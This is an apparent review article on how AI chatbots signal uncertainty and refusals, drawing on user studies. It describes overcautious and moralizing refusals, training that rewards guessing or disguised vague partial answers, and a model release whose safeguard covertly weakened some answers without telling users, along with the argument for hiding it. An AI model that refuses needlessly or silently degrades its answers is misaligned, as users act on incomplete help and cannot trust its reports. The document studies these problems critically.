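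Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read the models' usual answers and explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's confidence made readers better at judging how often the model was right and which answers to trust.

This is among the strongest evidence that uncertainty wording can work. It is also close to a test of comprehension, because people had to state the probability they took from the answer, though their estimates may also reflect their own knowledge of the subject. The improvement depended on the researchers having a good measure of the model's confidence to put into words. When a chatbot chooses its own phrases, they may not match its confidence as closely.

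The effect of length matters for developers. If a chatbot puts "probably" in the first sentence of a doubtful answer and then adds three paragraphs of background, the added length may cancel the effect of that word on readers, even if the background is all true.

In an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people, most of them using a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

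People may interpret the two kinds of phrase differently. "I'm not sure" describes the system, which suggests that a doctor or a medical website might know. "It's not clear" could mean that nobody knows, so there would be little point in looking elsewhere. Kim and colleagues measured agreement, accuracy and trust, so their results can't show whether people understood the phrases this way. It would be worth asking them, because a chatbot that writes "it's not clear" about a well-established dose could discourage people from looking it up.

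### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

A phrase such as "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. A reply about a medicine may describe correctly what the drug does but give the wrong dose. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty that varied in detail. The 192 participants, nearly all graduates, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could click on links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

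One group saw only the answers. Another saw a single bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker red meaning more uncertainty.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
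|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Scores for the arguments | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on single words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading single words, the most detailed warning, made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

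Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. Most of an answer might have no dark red, and a reader could take the unmarked words as safe. Cabrera and colleagues saw a similar effect with warnings about an AI's weak spots, but their AI was reliable outside those spots, while half the answers in the shading study were wrong.

The shading was also easy to misunderstand. It showed the model's uncertainty about each word choice, which is only loosely related to whether the claim was true. Duan and colleagues point out that similar measures can be high when a model is choosing between two wordings that mean the same thing. If the model gave "physician" and "doctor" similar probabilities, the word it chose would turn red, while a wrong dose with a high probability would stay unshaded. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, and others called them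 "visual noise."

By contrast, people who saw the diagram searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw only the answers, and were also less likely to click on links. One participant who didn't check explained that the AI had summarized "all key information." Some people seem to have treated the scores as a check that the system had already done for them. But the diagram also gave people arguments for and against the claim, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the uncertainty scores caused.

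The diagram may have helped people save their effort for the answers that needed checking, which would make some loss of checking acceptable. People who saw it searched on about 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right, a significant difference that was absent among people who saw only the answers. But their searches did not lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were too hard to settle with a quick search.

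The score for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or checking, but both the score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers.

These results don't show that people misunderstood the displays. The scores came from a model that was often confident when it was wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left them that way to reflect current systems. A participant who correctly understood a low uncertainty score on a wrong answer and accepted the answer would count as relying too much on the AI. Participants answered comprehension questions after a tutorial, but the experiment's results concern agreement, checking, confidence and accuracy. To separate misreading from bad scores, the researchers would have had to ask what people thought the scores and the shading meant.

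### Words, percentages and labels

Replacing "likely" with "80%" tells readers which number is meant, but they also have to know what the 80% is a percentage of. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight regular AI users mock-ups of chatbots that reported their confidence, and found in interviews that they disagreed about what the percentage referred to. Most of the research team worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot, at the time.

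Some interviewees thought that a confidence of 85% meant the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

These readings lead to different behavior. If 85% of an answer about a medicine is accurate, the reader should look for the wrong part. If the whole answer has an 85% chance of being right, she may want to confirm the dose before taking anything. If the AI has already checked everything, she can stop reading. Eight people are too few to show how common each misunderstanding is, but enough to show that readers can misunderstand a percentage that isn't explained. Most of the eight nevertheless preferred percentages to labels such as "high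 confidence," because numbers seemed more exact.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw a picture of one conversation, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw one of five displays: a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, icons for sources, or icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed. When a display expressed confidence, the level could be high or low (85% or 30% for the percentages), regardless of whether the answer was right.

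An answer's stated confidence, high or low, made little difference to how accurate people thought it was. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. The low-confidence rating is still well above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people did not think those answers were probably wrong. The format did not significantly change this effect.

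People may have missed the display, misunderstood it, disbelieved it or trusted their own judgment more. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measured people's impressions of the answer and the chatbot. It didn't test comprehension or what people would do with the answer.

Before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw a confidence label trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who saw a percentage. After they found out, the differences between the formats disappeared. The initial difference is a weak argument for labels, because many of the answers were wrong and it would be bad for people to trust those more.

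Replacing words with numbers can prevent misreadings of an AI system's confidence, but it can introduce a larger error if the numbers are wrong. In the study by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5 mini either stated its confidence as a number or expressed any doubts in words. The numbers had a lower calibration error on the hardest of three sets of questions (29 points, compared with 34 for the words). On the other two sets, the words had lower errors (21 and 23 points, compared with 32 and 33 for the numbers).

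The best format probably depends on what the reader needs to do. For a casual question, such as one about a plant, "probably" may be enough. When a decision depends on the odds, as with the boiler part, a number is more useful. Ballon reports Kejriwal's suggestion that AI systems give numerical ranges along with words such as "likely." The misunderstandings in the interviews suggest that systems should also explain what the number counts, for example "About eight in ten answers like this one are right." That wording would rule out the idea that 80% of the answer is accurate, and it would remind the reader that her answer could be one of the wrong ones. None of these experiments tested such a sentence.

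When an AI system is unsure about a single fact, saying so in words is likely to be clearer than shading the text. A saver who reads "I'm not sure the £20,000 limit still applies this year" knows what to look up and doesn't need a color key. She is also less likely to assume that the rest of the answer has been checked.

Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err on the side of reporting low confidence, because people's trust fell more when a high-confidence answer proved wrong than when a low-confidence answer proved right. But a wrong answer lowers trust whichever level of confidence the chatbot reports. On the five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when people learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. The average fall was only 0.15 points larger for high-confidence answers than for low-confidence ones.

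Deliberately understating confidence also has drawbacks. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time but reports 65% would persuade the woman with the broken boiler to give up an average saving of £20. If it hedged everything, people couldn't tell which of its doubts were real, and its uncertainty statements would be no more informative than a standing notice.

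## Refusals that users can see

When an AI system is too unsure to give even a hedged answer, it can decline to give one. It may also decline because it has no way of doing what the user asks, or because its maker's rules forbid it. The user then has to manage without the answer, and to do that well she needs to know four things:

- that the system has refused
- how much of her request it has refused
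- whether the cause is missing knowledge, missing ability or a rule
- what she can do next

The cause matters because it affects where she should turn.

| Cause | What the user can infer | A sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Somebody else may know the answer | Look in a more specialized or more recent source |
| Missing ability | The task may be easy for a person or another tool | Do that part herself, or supply what the system lacks |
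| A rule | The system may be able to answer but won't | Explain why she is asking, or ask a professional |

Suppose a saver asks a chatbot how much more she can pay into her Isas this year, and it replies, "I can't help with that." She knows it has refused, but "that" could mean the whole subject or only the part about her own accounts. "Can't" could mean that the chatbot doesn't know this year's limit, can't see her accounts or isn't allowed to discuss personal finances. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes refusals where a model is unable to do something from those where it ought not to, but people use "can't" for both. The saver may conclude nobody can tell her, or waste time rephrasing a question the chatbot could never answer.

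If the chatbot can't give her a figure because it can't see her accounts, it could write: "I can't see your Isa accounts, so I can't work out your figure, but here is how to do it. Ask each provider how much you've paid in since April 6. Add up the amounts and subtract the total from this year's limit, which is on the tax authority's website." She would then know why the chatbot hasn't given her a figure, what it has left for her to do and how to do it. The reply helps only if the reason is true. If the company had forbidden its chatbot to discuss tax, the sentence about her accounts would mislead her.

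Some questions call for a correction rather than a refusal. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a post from the American AI research institute Ai2, gives the example "Name Earth's two moons." Someone who got "I can't help with that" in reply might go on believing that there are two.

An AI developer may be right to keep the reason for a refusal vague, since explaining a rule about weapons precisely could help someone get around it. The system can still make clear that it is refusing and how much of the request it is refusing, which is roughly what Anthropic asks of Claude.

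### True answers, false answers and refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how people react when an AI system refuses to answer and when it answers wrongly. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that appeared to come from an AI system in real time. The researchers had actually used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beforehand to prepare a true answer, a false answer and a refusal for each question. For example, one question was whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf. The true answer was that they can't, and the false answer was that they can exaggerate details if it helps the case.

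The researchers divided people into five groups. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals, with eight true and eight false answers, and the other two saw four refusals, with seven of each. In each pair, one group saw refusals that stated only that the system was "unable to answer that question." The other group's refusals added a reason, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information." People rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5 and the accuracy of the answers on a similar scale.

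| Group | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
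| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

People were much more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They rated the false answers near the middle of the accuracy scale, so they probably believed some of them and were unsure about others. The result therefore does not show that they preferred answers they knew to be false.

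Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, still more than a point below the rating for false answers. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. The smaller rise could also be due to repetition. People who got two refusals saw each reason once, while people who got four saw each reason twice in almost identical words and may have started to see them as boilerplate. A reason that referred to the particular question might have raised satisfaction more.

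The low ratings are partly due to the question, which was "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" A refusal contains no answer, so someone who understood it perfectly and knew where to look next could reasonably have given it a 1.

People viewed refusals more favorably in principle. At the end of the study, they mostly agreed that it is more ethical for AI systems to refuse than to risk giving false information (an average of 4.12 out of 5). They were neutral about whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.03). The five groups did not differ significantly in their overall opinion of the system, which combined ratings of its competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and other qualities.

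The exception was people with a high "need for cognitive closure," a preference for definite answers that the researchers measured with six questions. Those one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes refused. They also perceived less difference in accuracy between true and false answers (0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people one standard deviation below the average). So the users who most want definite answers may also be somewhat worse at spotting wrong ones.

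Nahar and colleagues found that people rated the accuracy of a system's answers about the same whether or not it sometimes admitted it couldn't answer. People did not seem to take these refusals as evidence that the system was being selective and that its other answers were therefore more credible.

Participants in this experiment were right not to take the system's refusals as a sign that its answers were reliable. The researchers rotated the refusals among the questions, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. To learn whether users can recognize selective refusals, researchers would have to show them a system that mostly refuses the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

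The experiment also did not test whether people understood the reasons. A user who learns that the system found too little information should try a more specialized source. If it found conflicting information, she should compare several sources and distrust the first confident answer she finds. Nahar and colleagues found no differences in how people responded to the two reasons, but ratings can't show whether participants understood both and found them equally acceptable or paid no attention to which one they got.

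### How models refuse and what people like

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial: brief, factual, opinionated and diverting. They ran one study on requests a model is technically unable to fulfill and another on requests its policies restrict. Participants found the brief denials, which gave no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. Participants generally appreciated the diverting denials.

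A diversion can serve a user well or badly. If a chatbot can't book a doctor's appointment, an offer to draft a message to the clinic gets the user closer to one. But a user who happily follows a diversion may forget that she didn't get what she came for. She might rate an unhelpful diversion as highly as a helpful one.

Votes on a public website show a similar dislike of refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see two models' replies to the same prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals for technical reasons won 16%, and refusals for ethical reasons won 8% overall and 4% against ordinary replies.

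Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive, for instance if it involved something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and stuck to the subject of the prompt. Voters therefore seem to consider whether a refusal is justified as well as whether it is annoying. The data don't show why someone voted against a refusal. A user who asks for a rude limerick and gets a lecture may understand the reason completely but think it's silly, while another may think the chatbot has accused her of something.

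A classification published in August 2026 makes it easier to see what refusals actually contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, first record whether a model complied fully, partly or not at all. If it didn't comply, they record its main reason, whether it refused explicitly, and features such as apologies, expressions of sympathy and alternatives. They divide the reasons into four types:

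- **Bare:** the model gives no real reason. "I can't help with that" is one of their examples.
- **Capacity:** the model lacks the access, tools, knowledge or human qualities that the request calls for.
- **Policy:** the model's guidelines or programming don't allow it.
- **Ethics:** the request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong.

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 responses, after comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of 100. The models refused 77% of the time. In nine out of ten refusals, the model stated outright that it wouldn't do what the user had asked, so users should seldom have trouble noticing these refusals. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, cited policy in 6% and a lack of capacity in 1%, and gave no reason in the other 23%. Refusals without a reason came mostly from older models.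 GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

Next steps were less common. Models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals, though the offer could be just a general invitation to ask other questions. In 39% of refusals, they gave a substantive alternative, such as suggesting ways to secure one's own account to a user who wanted to hack someone else's.

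These percentages describe refusals of harmful requests, and everyday refusals may differ considerably. A chatbot that can't open a file presumably cites a lack of ability much more often than 1% of the time. The capacity category is also too broad for everyday use, because a user needs a better source when the chatbot lacks knowledge but may only need to paste in a document when it lacks access.

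Whether a refusal cites policy or ethics matters most to people whose requests are innocent. Suppose a novelist asks how a con artist might fool a bank clerk. If the chatbot replies that helping people commit fraud is wrong, she learns that it has judged her, and perhaps that she shouldn't have asked. If it replies that its rules restrict instructions for fraud, she can see that it may have misunderstood and explain that she is writing a novel. Li and colleagues suspect that moral judgments will make some users feel ashamed or provoked, but they did not test this on users. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, also found that chatbots moralize, even in refusals that start with an apology.

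The apologies have since largely disappeared from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Li and colleagues found them in more than 90% of refusals by the two companies' models from early 2024, and in no more than 4% by early 2026. The words "I'm sorry" did not tell users why the model had refused or where else to look, though they may miss the courtesy.

### When the user is in distress

A misunderstood refusal can do more harm in a conversation about mental health. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use AI models for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the workers. Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support, and participants volunteered, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

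One man told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. The reply included a reason and a next step, but he hadn't asked for advice, and it made him feel watched. "You're not sure what they're gonna use the information for," he told the researchers.

One of the mental health workers warned that somebody who already felt hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me." The refusal more likely came from a safety rule about the subject, which has no bearing on whether a friend or a counselor would want to help. Someone who draws the wrong conclusion may stop looking for help. Knowing why the chatbot refused may not fully prevent this. One user accepted that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help. Moral judgments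 in a refusal could make this worse, and Li and colleagues found them in about 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm.

Gentler wording can make a refusal harder to recognize. One woman felt shame when a chatbot refused her bluntly, but she had come to prefer blunt refusals to being steered toward another topic because they were "easy to identify." She called the softer ones "camouflage," though she thought they might feel kinder to people new to chatbots.

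The same woman liked a line from the companion app Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." It blames the system rather than the user. But if the refusal comes from a permanent rule, the line is false, and a user who believes it may wait and try the app again next month, even though she needs someone to talk to tonight. A system could be kind and truthful by saying something like "I'm not able to talk about this safely, and you haven't done anything wrong by bringing it up," and then telling the user where to find help.

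Choosing where to send people for help is difficult. Refusals often end with advice to see a professional or call a crisis line, and mental health workers in the study generally supported this. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it was right. The woman who disliked camouflage was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because a call might lead to a police visit. She understood the advice to call but didn't feel safe following it.

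One of the workers suggested offering a choice of services and asking the user which she would be more likely to use. Tang and colleagues worry that regulation may push companies toward standard messages instead. They cite California's law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

The angry man's change of mind also shows how much a rating can depend on when people give it. If he had rated ChatGPT's advice on the spot, the company would have recorded a failure. In the survey, users and workers rated the likely effects of refusals in various scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). They rated the short-term effects as slightly harmful (3.49) and the long-term effects as roughly neutral (4.07).

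### How training on ratings could reward guessing

Ratings matter because developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate or compare a model's replies and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Nahar and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply is "State College," which is wrong, and the other is that the model isn't confident enough to answer. A user may suspect that the first reply is wrong and still prefer it because it is concrete. If enough people prefer replies like that, the model learns to guess.

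The results of the experiment show how strong this incentive could be. Let *q* be the chance that a guess is right. In the group that saw two refusals with reasons, the average satisfaction with a guess would be:

3.77*q* + 2.99(1 − *q*)

A refusal with a reason was rated 1.91. A guess with an even chance of being right would be rated 3.38 on average, and a guess that was certain to be wrong would be rated 2.99. So a model trained only to maximize these ratings would never refuse. For a refusal to score as well as a guess with even odds, the developer would have to subtract almost three points for every false answer, and would need a way to identify false answers.

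Refusing only when the answer would have been false would still lower users' satisfaction. People who saw no refusals rated their 18 replies 3.38 on average. If a system had replaced two of their nine false answers with explained refusals, rated 1.91 each, they would have received fewer falsehoods, but their average rating would have fallen to about 3.26.

Real training need not work this way. Developers can give raters the correct answer, or reward a model directly for being right and penalize it for being wrong. The participants also had nothing riding on the answers, and people who had lost money by following a false one might rate it more harshly. The risk is greatest when a company learns from the quick reactions of ordinary users, who usually can't check an answer before they rate it. The same reactions can reward a model for disguising its refusals, since people prefer vague partial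 answers to flat refusals, as Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Let Them Down Easy!*

### What a comprehension question would add

Researchers could find out much more about refusals by asking people what they took them to mean. After the chatbot's reply about the Isas, for instance, they might ask the saver:

1. Did the chatbot do all of what you asked, part of it or none of it?
2. Why didn't it do the rest?
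3. Could somebody else do it?
4. What would you do next?

Letting people answer in their own words would be best, since multiple-choice questions may overstate understanding, as they probably did in studies of consent to clinical trials. The questions could also reveal when readers draw conclusions that a refusal doesn't support. If a chatbot says only "I can't help with that," the right answer to the question about the cause is that the chatbot didn't give one. If half of readers confidently replied that it wasn't allowed to discuss money, the developer would know that the wording was leading them to invent a reason.

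Refusal wordings could rank differently on comprehension and satisfaction. Replika's line about still learning might please most users but mislead them about why it refused, while a plain statement of the rule might please fewer users but give them the right reason. A developer who measured both could discard the wordings that people misunderstand and choose the one users like best from the rest.

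The explanations in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues would have been much easier to judge if participants had also been asked, "How would you go about finding the answer?" If people who read that the system had found conflicting information were more likely to mention comparing sources, the explanation would be useful even in the group with four refusals, where it did little to improve satisfaction.

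Good scores would not show that a system had refused the right things. The man who mentioned alcohol could have answered every question about the chatbot's reply correctly, even though the chatbot had no reason to refuse him. A company also should not quiz people who have just been refused help in a crisis. It could test the wording beforehand on volunteers, including some who have been through a crisis and can describe how they would have read it then.

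## Refusals that users cannot see

A chatbot can refuse without saying so by giving a deliberately vague answer. In the experiment described in *Let Them Down Easy!*, people liked this better than any other way of refusing.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write a full answer and four kinds of refusal to each of 20 questions that sounded harmless, such as how to check someone's academic achievements. They gave 480 American participants motives for asking, some innocent (an employer checking an applicant) and some harmful (someone trying to get into a university's records). Each participant read four full answers and one of each kind of refusal (3,840 replies in total). The table shows how many points lower participants rated the refusals than the full answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

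| Reply | What it does | Compliance with the request | Satisfaction | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaborating | 4.18 lower | 3.45 lower | 2.63 lower |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 3.39 lower | 2.68 lower | 1.10 lower |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related information | 3.13 lower | 2.74 lower | 1.77 lower |
| Partial compliance | Seems to cooperate but is vague or incomplete on purpose, with no statement of refusal | 1.34 lower | 1.41 lower | 0.94 lower |
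| Full compliance | Answers completely and specifically | – | – | – |

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did, and participants' motives had very little effect on the ratings. Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers use partial compliance more. The nine AI models they tested used it less often than other kinds of refusal, and reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last.

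But people have no reason to resent a refusal they haven't noticed. The survey had no question about whether the chatbot had withheld anything. The closest question was how far it had complied, and the drop of 1.34 points suggests that some people sensed something was missing. They may have thought the chatbot was withholding information, didn't know any more, or had explained itself badly, and someone who needed the information would respond differently in each case.

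People also rated how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. They rated vague answers at least as transparent as explained refusals, even though a vague answer hides the fact that the chatbot decided to disclose less. They were probably rating how open the reply sounded.

The experiment also doesn't show whether participants liked getting general information or just liked not being refused. No participant saw a vague answer with an added sentence such as "I've left out the details because someone could misuse them." If people liked that version nearly as much, developers could keep most of the benefit without hiding anything. A sharp drop in ratings would suggest that partial compliance is popular largely because people don't recognize it. Participants were also playing a role, whereas a real employer might be satisfied with a vague answer about academic records only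 until she tried to use it.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that limited some answers without notifying the user. It applied to work on frontier (most advanced) language models, such as building the systems that train them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description from the model's system card, a 319-page document about its tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or training it slightly further. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user." Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

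Anthropic says in its revised *System Card* (2026) that it was worried about speeding up other developers, whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. It was unsure how severe this danger was.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but a researcher who read the system card could learn only that Fable 5 might weaken some answers, not which ones. Most users probably knew even less, because Anthropic's launch announcement didn't mention the hidden safeguard. The announcement did promise to tell users whenever a weaker model handled a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model).

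*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both incorrectly reported that the safeguard quietly passed Fable 5 requests to a less capable model. The original system card ruled this out, and the revised one confirms that the first version of the safeguard modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running. Users can try a weaker model and learn what it does well, but they had no way to learn how well a deliberately limited Fable 5 performed.

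Researchers objected within hours, though not all for the same reason. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, was appalled at losing access "in an under the table fashion." Telling users about the safeguard would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about power. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the restriction as legitimate but calls hiding it a serious mistake.

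Anthropic apologized the day after the launch, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff," and said it would make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card on June 11. Requests the safeguard flagged would now go openly to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

### What the switching notice explains

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, describes how Claude's apps currently handle blocked requests. Automated checks examine every request, and when they block one, an Opus model normally answers instead. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If she has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and she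 can edit her message or send it to a less capable model herself.

A user who is notified of a switch knows that Fable 5 didn't write the answer, but may not know why. Anthropic's help page lists four subjects that can trigger a switch, but doesn't say that the notice gives a reason. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A student who uploads lecture notes might trigger a switch because of one page about toxins, and then waste time rewording a question that was fine.

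The label also doesn't show what the answer lacks. Anthropic expects Opus to be helpful for most legitimate requests, and a user with a simple question may lose nothing. But if her question is difficult, she has to work out whether Opus missed a problem that a stronger model would have found.

Users of other companies' products may learn less. When a developer's software sends a request directly to Claude and the checks block it, the software receives a refusal that includes a category for the reason. Another model answers only if the developer has set that up. Users find out about the refusal or the change of model only if the developer tells them.

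Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes all such switches as "transparent," meaning that the user gets the notice and the label. This standard covers disclosure, but users could still misunderstand the notice. The page also directs some security professionals and life sciences organizations to programs where they can apply for fuller access. A scientist is more likely to apply if she knows that a safeguard is affecting her work.

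### Safe completions and switching at OpenAI

OpenAI trains its models to leave out dangerous details while still helping where they can. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Older models answered or refused mainly based on the apparent intent of the request. For example, o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting fireworks at a distance when the question sounded technical, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

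The newer method teaches a model to choose among three kinds of response:

- a full answer to a harmless request
- general guidance, without practical instructions, when the rules restrict the subject but don't forbid it
- a polite refusal, with a brief reason and alternatives, when no part of the request is safe to fulfill

In a later stage of training, the model earns a reward for each response to a safety-related request:

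*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is a score for helpfulness and *s* a score for safety, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe response gets a safety score of zero, so its overall score is zero however helpful it is. A safe response can score well for helpfulness by doing the task or by giving a "transparent, well-reasoned" refusal with good alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It made responses more helpful, and safer when a request could have a legitimate or a harmful use. The results don't show whether users would realize that a general answer had left something out.

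GPT-5's published answer to the fireworks question begins by listing the kinds of detail it won't provide and explaining that they could enable harm. It then suggests consulting manufacturers' data and a licensed professional. A reader would know what has been left out and could look for it elsewhere. But the description of general guidance, unlike that of a refusal, doesn't require the model to give a reason or mention what it has omitted.

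Whether a model learns to tell users that it has left something out may depend on the helpfulness score. Suppose a safe general answer scores 0.6 without a sentence about what it omits. If adding the sentence raises the score to 0.7, training will favor including it. If the scoring program penalizes anything that sounds like a refusal and lowers the score to 0.5, training will favor leaving the sentence out. The safety score is 1 either way. These numbers are invented, but the ratings in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggest that many users would prefer the answer without the sentence. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead tries to preserve the refusal while adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

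OpenAI has also switched models during conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which it detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer thinking before they answer. Later that month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that the system switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

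A user can't ask about a switch between models unless she suspects one. In this case, the substitute model may well have given her a better answer, because OpenAI had found that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently. But a user who was used to one model's manner might have thought the chatbot had turned cold toward her, when a different model was replying.

OpenAI later planned to notify some users without waiting for them to ask. A user in the company's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI's plan to add notifications to Codex, its coding tool, for people rerouted by cybersecurity checks. The wording suggests that the rerouting began before the notifications were ready.

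### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained why it had hidden Fable 5's safeguard in a statement that Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some people would use full answers to do serious harm, so the system should limit its help with certain requests.
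2. If they can see each time the safeguard acts, they can probe it for weaknesses.
3. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, which takes longer to achieve or means blocking more harmless requests.
4. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so the developer can aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner.
5. So hiding the safeguard can protect the public while interfering with fewer honest users.

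The argument against concealment starts from what those honest users believe:

1. People reasonably assume that an answer is the system's best attempt unless they learn otherwise.
2. A weakened answer can look like an ordinary one.
3. So an honest user whom the safeguard flags by mistake may act on a poor answer as if it were complete.
4. She doesn't know to seek help elsewhere or report the mistake.
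5. So a hidden mistake can do her more harm than a visible one, and is less likely to get corrected.

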